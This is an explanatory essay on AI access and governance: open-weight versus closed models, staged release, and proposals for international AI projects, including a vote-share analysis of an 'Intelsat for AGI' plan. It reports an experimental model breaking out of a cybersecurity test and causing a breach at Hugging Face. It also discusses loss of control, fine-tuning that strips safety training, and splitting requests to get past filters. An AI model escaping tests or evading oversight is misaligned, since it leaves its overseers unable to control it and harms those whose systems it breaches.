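# International AI consortiums and open-weight models with built-in safety: widening access to AI while limiting its risks

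## The choice between wide access and control

International AI consortiums and open-weight models with built-in safety are two proposed ways of spreading the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence without spreading its dangers as widely. In a consortium, several governments sponsor and oversee one project to develop advanced AI, with or without companies as partners. In the open-weight approach, a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, after building in safeguards meant to survive modification by others. Both proposals respond to the problem that the forms of access that reach the most people also leave a powerful system's developer with the least control over how people use or modify it.

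### Weights, open models and closed models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output. The finished numbers, called weights, contain everything the model has learned. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but producing the weights takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks.

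People can also change a finished model's weights through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small dataset to alter what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a model to improve its legal drafting, or a university might do so to make it work better in a minority language. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but the tendency to refuse is also stored in the weights, so anyone who can retrain them can try to remove it.

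The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an app or an API, an online interface that other programs can send requests to. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers hold back the training data and code, and some attach conditions (Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive license). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes open models from closed ones by whether the weights are widely available, because many of the risks that people attribute to open models arise once the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

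How much the choice between wide access and control matters depends on what the model can do. A decision about access that is harmless for a weak model may be reckless for a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. It may be even more reckless for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do.

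### Five levels of access

Developers have more options than keeping a model secret or giving it away. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) called that choice a false dichotomy and pointed to a gradient of access that the researcher Irene Solaiman had described. Five points on the gradient differ in what the developer can still do after giving people access.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
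|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | All use, since only staff use the model | Any fault it finds | The whole model |
| Use through an API | Answers to their requests | Requests and answers | Any fault it finds, for all users at once | One account or the whole service |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Their own version, on the developer's computers | The training examples as well | The original model and, by retraining, the customers' versions | Any version |
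| Licensed weights | A copy, for chosen recipients | Whatever the license lets it inspect | Only copies whose holders install the new version | The legal right to use the copy |
| Published weights | A copy, for anyone | Almost nothing | Only copies whose holders install the new version | Nothing |

A developer that doesn't release a model's weights still has to protect them from theft. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers tend to keep their most capable models closed, so a thief would get those models and could remove their safeguards.

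API access is the standard commercial arrangement. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls the idea behind it structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, people reach the model only through an interface where the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards are imperfect because a user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, asking in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. The developer also sees the requests but often knows little about what people do with the answers.

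When a developer sells fine-tuning through its API, customers can alter a model without holding its weights. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* points out that fine-tuning can strip safety features from closed models too. This can happen by accident, because even harmless, commonly used datasets have weakened models' safety training (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can screen the training examples, filter the output and delete the model.

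Licensed weights are different because the recipient holds a working copy of the model. Recipients might be auditors, universities or allied governments. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes this kind of gated access for people such as auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its flaws). The developer then controls the model mostly through a contract, but a recipient who breaks the contract still has the model, and a single leak can make the weights public. A license attached to weights that anyone can download, like Meta's, gives even less control because the developer has not chosen who holds the copies.

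A developer can also open a model in stages. Z.ai, a Chinese company that had already released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, at first gave the next version, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading American models in the comparison. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that staged release should be standard practice, with a model becoming more open as its developer demonstrates its safety.

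### Why publication is final

No one can undo the last step, releasing the weights, because downloaded copies sit on private disks and other websites that the developer can't reach. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but someone determined will find another copy. If researchers discover a flaw, the developer can publish a better version, but people who built products on the old one may never switch, and a person using the model to do harm has every reason not to. Whoever runs the model can also disable the marks that identify AI-generated text or images.

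A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of the problem. It gives a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous a reason to wait. The developer can keep the model closed, learn more and publish later, whereas one that publishes and then discovers the danger can do little except warn people. But waiting also leaves people who need the model without it, and does little to reduce the risk if an equally capable model is already public.

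### Four dangers

Misuse is the danger people raise most often against open weights. A hosted service keeps a record of use, which may deter attackers. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* compares hacking with a closed frontier model to "hiding in a panopticon" because the attackers' methods and targets pass through the developer's systems, where someone may later read them. With a capable open-weight model, attackers no longer have that worry. This is a plausible argument about attackers' motives, not a measurement of them. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect those models to add risk mainly from well-resourced attackers.

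Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported a mild case in July 2026. OpenAI said that one of its own experimental models had caused the break-in after it broke out of a cybersecurity test. A closed developer can therefore face this danger without publishing a model. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does. However, Concordia AI, a safety organization, produced their framework jointly with Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open models. A lack of evidence this early is also weak reassurance. If a published model turned out to be good at evading oversight, every copy would have the same flaw and nobody could recall them.

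The danger of keeping models closed is that it concentrates power. If a handful of companies or governments hold the only copies of the most capable systems, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this worry in Hall's (2026) *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He also doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

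Countries without a frontier developer of their own have the same worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that such a country may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control over systems that its hospitals, industry and defense rely on. The supplier's government can cut off access, as happened in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Open weights partly solve this problem, since nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own machines. Malaysians describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", but an article in Lawfare points out that the free weights are useless without far more expensive components, which may come from the same foreign supplier.

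### How reducing one danger can worsen another

The break-in at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, illustrates the conflict between access and control. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions taken by the intruding AI agents. They first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs. This required submitting the attackers' actual commands and code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attackers' data, including the stolen credentials it contained, never left the company's systems.

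So a safeguard against misuse hindered the people under attack, and their reliance on outside suppliers became a problem just when speed mattered. But GLM-5.2 is useful to intruders for the same reasons it was useful to the defenders, and Z.ai cannot see how either group uses it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at the time of testing, four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

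Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. Providers could also reduce the conflict by giving verified defenders wider permissions, and some already offer special access to researchers who study defense. But the provider would still decide who counts as a defender, and the victim would have to send sensitive data to another company during a crisis.

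### What the two mechanisms change

In a consortium, member countries jointly fund a closed model and share decisions about it, so none of them relies entirely on another country's company. The weights can stay private, which lets the project monitor use and correct faults. Countries outside the consortium may be as dependent as before, and members have to trust one another with a very powerful system.

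Built-in safety changes what a published model can do. The filters around a hosted model are separate programs that someone running a private copy can leave out, so built-in safeguards have to be in the weights themselves. A developer might keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to lose a body of knowledge, or try to make the weights hard to retrain for harm. If this works, people get a model they can own and adapt with less risk that it will help someone build a weapon. It helps much less with abilities that are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model stripped of its knowledge of hacking could not have done the log analysis at Hugging Face.

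Five questions bring out what any such proposal trades away.

- Who gains access? "Anyone can download it" in practice means anyone with the hardware to run it. For a consortium, the answer should cover outsiders as well as members, and say whether they get the weights or only an API.
- To how capable a system? An older or deliberately limited model is a different offer from the frontier one. With open weights, the relevant capability includes whatever fine-tuning can add later.
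- Who can misuse it? The list includes anonymous downloaders, but also licensees, thieves, the project's own staff and its member governments.
- Who can stop it? A good answer names a person or body with both the authority and the technical means. For published weights there is no such body.
- Who holds power over it? Somebody sets the rules, chooses the users and collects the income. An off switch is itself a form of power over everyone who relies on the system, so a proposal that answers the fourth question well may have made this one harder.

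## Four kinds of international AI project and what each is for

Governments that want to build AI together have to decide first what the project is for. Its purpose largely determines who has to be a member and whether anyone outside may keep building. Most proposals fit one of four kinds:

- An exclusive global project develops the most powerful AI while its members ban everyone else from doing so.
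- A US-led allied project tries to get so far ahead of its rivals that it can afford to be careful.
- A partnership of countries outside the lead gives its members a system that no foreign government can cut off.
- A joint research body works on shared problems, such as safety, and leaves frontier models to others.

### An exclusive global project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making one high-security facility the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. They worried that testing a finished model would be too late, because a model could become dangerous during training, so they wanted to control training itself. They chose to do this by controlling compute, because chips are physical objects and easier to detect than data or algorithms.

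The restrictions would have two levels. National regulators would monitor and audit any training run above a lower "Frontier Threshold". Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", only the consortium could train models. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would have to block the forbidden ones, and member governments would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that cloud companies block any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) in total. This limit was strict even then, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, took about 20 times as much, according to figures in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

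Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move to more capable models slowly, and only after succeeding. The first products would be narrow systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have the results. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the income from them. The proposal allows many countries to join the ban while only a few take part in the research, so few would handle the most advanced systems during development.

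This would lower risk only if compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. The paper concedes that better algorithms may let developers build more capable models with less compute, and it recommends lowering the limit over time. But a falling limit would apply to more universities and ordinary companies each year, making the ban harder to enforce. The paper also acknowledges that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution.

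The hardest condition to meet is that nearly every country capable of a large training run has to join, or the members have to stop it from doing one. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, saying only that the United States and a few others might start with national bans and build a treaty on them. Their safety argument depends on how the worldwide ban would be achieved, though a short paper can reasonably leave that out. They accept that safer designs may be less capable and less attractive commercially, so unsafe ones would win in open competition. Without the ban, MAGIC would have to compete as another developer, and it would probably be slow.

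Some people who favor a ban object to exempting the consortium. Training needs a limit because nobody knows how to control the AI that a run above it might produce. An AI that escapes control is just as dangerous if an international organization built it. If the limit is so low that crossing it is clearly safe, governments will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, the consortium shouldn't cross it either.

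Under the proposal, researchers who can't prove their models safe at one level would stop building and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for a MAGIC, adds that a global cap on compute would let it do its research without getting locked into a race. A body without competitors can postpone a training run, while a company that waits may lose its customers and its lead. The run itself is no safer when an international body conducts it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes a similar merged project, without a treaty ban, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Members would concentrate first on building data centers that even a hostile state couldn't steal from, then on shared safety research and a plan, and then on making AI much more capable. Brundage expects these steps to overlap but wants as much of the security and safety work as possible done early.

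This is a decent answer if someone can tell when a model is safe enough and can make the project obey. The MAGIC paper doesn't specify who would do this. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a condition that captures the real risk is usually hard to check unambiguously, and that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy its wording regardless of its intent. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh mass unemployment, for example, against the risk of extinction differently from the council. There isn't much precedent, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, lists conditions that would end it.

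Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which an organization founded at its start would specify when development can safely go further. An exclusive project would be easier to defend if it followed this sequence. The ban would apply to everyone at first, including the consortium, and the consortium's exemption would begin only after a separate body had set the test for safe development. A separate body should set the test because researchers who want to continue their own work are badly placed to decide whether it is safe.

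### A US-led allied project

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a less drastic arrangement that doesn't need the whole world to agree. The US government would partner with democratic allies, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and with leading companies, such as Nvidia and OpenAI. He argues that frontier training is becoming too expensive for universities, startups and almost all companies. If so, the realistic options are projects run by a few giant companies, one government or a group of allies. Belfield ranks the three on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

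| Quality | Private project | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair, and it spreads the benefits) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (it tests thoroughly before deployment) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (it avoids a harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (it doesn't provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
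| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one author's judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The reasons behind them are more useful than the numbers. Companies feel pressure from competitors and shareholders to release products quickly, and their security is weaker than a state's. A national project can impose military-grade security, but it alarms other countries and gives one government a great deal of power. An allied project ranks first on most qualities but last on feasibility. Feasibility deserves more than an equal share of the weight among the seven qualities, because a project that never starts has none of the other advantages.

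Belfield would build the partnership in five phases:

1. Members agree on funding, partners and a location. They commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. They build a pilot cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot works, they repeat the exercise on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
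4. Remaining private and national projects join. Nobody bans them from working alone, but chipmakers sell the best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership.
5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries, in the manner of nuclear arms control.

People in member countries could use the model through a central API. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares this second route to a central plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts any. The comparison understates how hard the inspectors' job would be, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas diverted uranium is missing from the store.

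The partnership is meant to lower risk mainly by getting far enough ahead of its rivals to spend extra months on testing without being overtaken. But American models are already about seven months ahead of China's, by the estimate that Finke uses, and American companies are also racing one another. The partnership would therefore gain most of that extra time only in the fourth phase, when its American competitors have joined. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use the time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US government project keep the option of abandoning a rapid push to build AGI. The project would need procedures for an emergency pause and a plan for high-stakes diplomacy, in case strong evidence emerged that nobody could build AGI safely in time.

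China's absence is the main weakness. Belfield thinks that including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage, and the partnership would prolong the existing restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which favors a coalition of democracies, lists racing or conflict as a possible cost of leaving China out. (Forethought sets a high bar for AGI: it must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.)

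Supporters of racing to AGI think the greater danger is that an authoritarian government will develop it first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a program to develop AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

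Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons to fear a race between the United States and China: the other side might win, the competition might start a war, or one side might rush and build an AI that nobody can control. War is a risk partly because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines and missile launchers, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. Some experts think countermeasures would protect the deterrent, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, an allied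 project presented as a way to win could help start the race.

Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten China less than an American one. One leader could secretly order a surprise attack with a national system, but it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join such a plan in secret. A joint project also has to tell its members when a training run will start and how much compute it will use. The members could share some of this with China, along with edited risk assessments, without giving away an advantage.

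The argument about surprise attack is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Belfield's own forecast of how the partnership would work. He expects Washington to make the decisions and the allies to hear about them or give advice. The allies would have no vote to block an attack, so China's reassurance would come from their ability to object, leak or leave. Sharing records also doesn't help with China's other fear, of falling permanently behind. Belfield writes that a rival that can't win the race can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten coercive action. A longer lead gives the partnership more time for safety work, but it also gives China more to fear. This is a good reason to begin talks with China during the pilot rather than in the fifth phase, when Chinese leaders would already have watched the partnership absorb nearly every other Western developer.

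### A partnership of countries outside the lead

Many countries could come to depend on whichever project wins. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and compute but too little to sustain frontier development alone. If such a country builds its economy on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can raise the price, copy its data or withdraw the service. If it holds back to avoid these risks, it may fall behind economically and militarily.

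Open-weight models seem to be an inexpensive option, and Abecassis and colleagues agree that they may be adequate for many commercial purposes. However, they expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models once the models become dangerous enough, which would leave the countries relying on them further behind. Publishing the weights of past models also doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next version.

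One proposal is for bridge powers to build a frontier model together. Running a model costs more as the number of users grows, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so it makes sense to share the training. Members would pool money, computing capacity and researchers in a few main centers. In return, their governments and companies would get guaranteed, cheap access to the finished model, which local companies could adapt for their own customers. The founders would choose whether to license the model, run it centrally for members or publish it. With their own frontier model, members could also bargain over international AI rules instead of accepting what the United States and China decide.

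The partnership could be useful without overtaking the leaders. A model somewhat behind the frontier could still run public services, and the project would train researchers and build infrastructure in any case. But according to the memo, only models competitive with the frontier would reduce members' vulnerability, and suitable chips come mostly from American companies, so some of the dependence would move from models to hardware. Members would also have to keep sharing even when one of them saw an advantage in withholding something.

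The memo gives some grounds for thinking that another frontier developer would make the race worse. It urges governments to act quickly before the opportunity passes, and it expresses hope that the partnership might eventually surpass the frontier. A latecomer trying to catch up has obvious reasons to skip safety tests.

The memo predicts a better kind of competition, in which a responsible public project could attract the best researchers and push other employers to improve. Those researchers are scarce, and many of them dislike the secrecy of the big companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds, as a speculative idea, that a neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might calm a race between states, because a country that lost would have less to fear. Nobody has tested either prediction because, as the memo notes, multinational frontier development has no direct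 precedent. I also expect the danger of speeding up the race to grow with the partnership's success, because the leaders can ignore a project that stays a year behind.

 

Belfield thinks allies with a credible project of their own would have a better chance of getting Washington to include them in an American one. Forethought lists threats excluded democracies could make for the same purpose, such as racing faster with fewer precautions or selling model weights to China. Part of their leverage would therefore come from being able to make the race more dangerous. A partnership that wanted influence without adding to the danger could commit to precautions in advance, for example by publishing the tests its models must pass before each larger training run.

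### A joint research body

"CERN for AI" is named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for an AI equivalent back to Gary Marcus, a professor who wanted well-funded basic research with results that the whole world could use. The name has since been applied to very different projects, so anyone judging a proposal needs to know which kind it means. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions that would provide compute for any large research project, train frontier models, work on public goods such as clean energy, or study AI safety. Brundage also calls his merged frontier project a CERN for AI. Here the name means a body that does shared research, with no frontier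 model to sell and no authority over other developers.

CERN is a good model for funding an international AI project. Physicists needed ever larger machines, and CERN's members could decide on each new one separately instead of committing to everything at the start. It is a weaker model where secrecy matters. Belfield argues that rivals can cooperate on particle physics because it has little military use, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset. Large scientific collaborations can also be slow. ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

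A safety research body would lower risk by developing better ways to test and control AI, which developers everywhere could use. It would widen access to research more than to AI itself. Scientists from countries without large data centers could use its compute and study advanced models. The body would need companies to let outsiders examine their best models and to adopt what it discovers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* names getting that access as a main challenge, along with the risk of drawing safety researchers away from other work.

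Rival governments might join such a body if the work didn't strengthen the other side. To find areas where this is possible, Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. The first two worries are serious because safety work can also make models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. Asking a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out how much it can do, but it also improves the model's performance for any user.

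They judge two areas to be the least risky. One is research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute was used to train it. Checking a claim doesn't usually make the system more capable. A dishonest partner might hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to fake compliance, but developing the tool in public and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk. The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Developing these mostly involves writing down what both sides already know.

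Cooperation is harder on shared infrastructure and tests of AI capabilities. A joint computing cluster could train harmful systems as well as safe ones, and a realistic test of an AI's hacking ability might reveal weaknesses in a country's own networks. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule these areas out, and some work in them, such as testing for biased answers, carries little risk. They based their conclusions on reasoning about the technology and did not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Still, American and Chinese researchers already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose scientists most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans.

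Research on controlling AI may not restrain anyone, because a developer in a hurry can ignore even an excellent published method. Experience from the Cold War suggests that research can still help when the parties share an interest in safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both governments stood to gain from avoiding an accident, so the exchange needed no higher authority. A safety method that protects its user and takes little money or effort to adopt might spread in the same way.

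Many safeguards, however, delay a product or make it less capable, and developers in a race will probably adopt those only if a rule applies to their competitors too. Research can help governments agree on such a rule. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways of verifying nuclear tests, which helped later arms-control negotiations. An exclusive project would need similar verification methods to enforce its ban, and an allied project would need them to reassure China. A research body is therefore a sensible place to start even for governments that want something more ambitious, as long as they don't treat it as a substitute for limits on what developers may build.

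The table applies the five questions from the opening section to the four kinds of project.

| Project | Who gains access? | To how capable a system? | Who can misuse it? | Who can stop it? | Who holds power over it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive global project | Members get discoveries and later a share of the income; few people handle the systems | The most capable in the world, if the ban holds | Staff, member governments and thieves | The project itself, under its stopping rule; the proposal names no outside judge | Member governments, under voting rules still to be written |
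| US-led allied project | Users in member countries, through an API or a licensed local operator | A frontier model | The US government, licensees and thieves | The US government; allies can object or leave | Mainly the US government |
| Bridge-power partnership | Governments and companies in member countries; everyone, if the founders publish the weights | At or somewhat behind the frontier | Members, licensees and thieves; anyone, if the founders publish the weights | The partnership, unless it publishes the weights | The members jointly, though they depend on American chips |
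| Joint research body | Participating scientists, and anyone who reads the results | Whatever models developers let it study | Partners who steal secrets or plant flaws | Its funders can stop the research, but not other developers' models | Its funders set the research; developers keep control of their models |

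## Dividing votes, ownership and access

In the allied project that Belfield describes, Washington would make the decisions with advice from the allies. Forethought, a research organization, has published a more detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI", that would also let the allies block the most important decisions. The plan is named after the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. It comes with a draft treaty in plain English, so readers can check whether its rules would work as intended.

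The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, because they would bargain better together. Other governments and very large companies could join later by buying shares. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless the project gave them permission. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the AGI.

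### Shares and votes

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the project's limits on training. They would divide half of this equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to governments, companies and individuals outside the founding group, to help pay for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote.

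Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). They include what values and limits the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to publish its weights. Each founder's consent counts equally, regardless of its share of the votes. The United States would therefore need five other founders to pass a major decision, and any four founders could block one. The four chip-supplying countries could do this together, as could the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States.

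The other test, two thirds of the votes, is a much weaker check on the United States, and its strength depends on who buys the 23%.

| Shareholder | Share of ownership | Votes if countries buy all of the 23% | Votes if companies buy all of the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
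| Buyers outside the founding group | 23% | 23% | None |

If countries bought the entire 23% available, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision. The nine founders together would have 67%, just over two thirds, so countries outside the founding group could never block a decision that all the founders supported. This would be true even if China bought the whole 23% and every other outsider voted with it.

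Shares held by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought all 23 percentage points, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. It would reach two thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points. It would also be above two thirds on the first day, before the project had sold any of these shares, unless somebody else could vote the unsold ones. The project would have to make some of its most important choices early, such as which company will build the AGI. If the United States had two thirds of the votes, only the founders' consent would restrain it.

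These figures assume that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan is unclear about this, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and gives non-members only a share of the profits. If the 10% carried no votes, the American share would be 58% to 78%.

### The missing clause

The draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' consent, so major decisions need only two thirds of the votes. This is probably a mistake, since Forethought describes the note as work in progress and presents the limits on American power as one of its main purposes. But if governments signed the treaty as drafted and companies bought nearly all the shares on sale, the United States could set the AI's values, decide which countries are in good standing and amend the treaty without any other country's agreement. The plan also has technical safeguards,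 such as kill switches in the data centers and weights divided among the founders, but a government that can amend the treaty can try to abolish them.

The treaty should therefore require founder consent for major decisions, including any change to the consent rule. It should also ensure that sales to companies don't raise the American share of the votes, for example by dividing the lost votes among the other members.

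The treaty should also guarantee every founder a seat on the governing board. Under the plan, a country would need more than 1% of the investment to have one. The other eight founders would together own 15%, or less than 2% each on average, and the plan doesn't specify how they would divide it. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall below 1% and have no seat, even though it would count as one of the nine founders in major decisions.

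### What outsiders receive

A non-member country in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models through an API, the right to trade in AI-related products, a share of the ownership, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The draft treaty adds a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but does not define the phrase.

In return, the country must not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and others must be able to verify that it hasn't. The project could change this limit, which is about 50 times the number of operations used to train GPT-4. The country also must not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. If it breaks these conditions, it loses the benefits, and members stop all AI-related trade with it.

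Sharing votes, ownership and access with other countries is partly a matter of fairness and partly self-protection. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Countries that feared this might steal the weights, race ahead without precautions or bomb data centers. They would have less reason to do so if they benefited from the project and believed it would leave them alone.

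The free shares would be small. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% and a country of five million people about 0.03%. Even 0.03% of the profits could be a great deal of money if AGI did most of the world's work, but a share that small wouldn't give a country any power over the project.

Outsiders would still depend on the project's goodwill. The project chooses which models to offer them and can withdraw access. The draft treaty makes the right to buy the most advanced chips a benefit of membership, so outsiders might struggle to build an alternative. Members also decide whether a country is in good standing, and the draft provides no court where that country could appeal. The original Intelsat agreements provided for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes among participants. A similar tribunal, open to non-members, would make the promises to outsiders more believable.

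### How the original Intelsat worked

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government chose to share that lead. It wanted to achieve a quick success, reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to create a global system with other nations. The government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

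The 1964 satellite agreement took only two years to negotiate. Its text, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 participants and gives the United States 61% of the votes. Later members could take a combined 17% at most, reducing existing shares proportionally, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

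As in the AGI plan, the largest member could make ordinary decisions alone but needed support for important ones. On fourteen matters, including budgets and launches, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days on the type of satellite for global coverage, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

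Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, about two years later than planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971, but it remained small.

The United States had got its favorable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement (United Nations, 1981) capped each board member's share of the votes at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other members. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however few votes they had. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

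Forethought's rule for founders requires six of nine to agree, which is all but three, the same margin as at Intelsat. At Intelsat, a vote by that margin could replace the weighted vote, so smaller countries could overrule the United States, whereas in the AGI project they could only stop the United States from acting.

| Year | Member countries | American share |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 19 | 61% of votes |
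| 1973 | About 85 | No more than 40% of votes |
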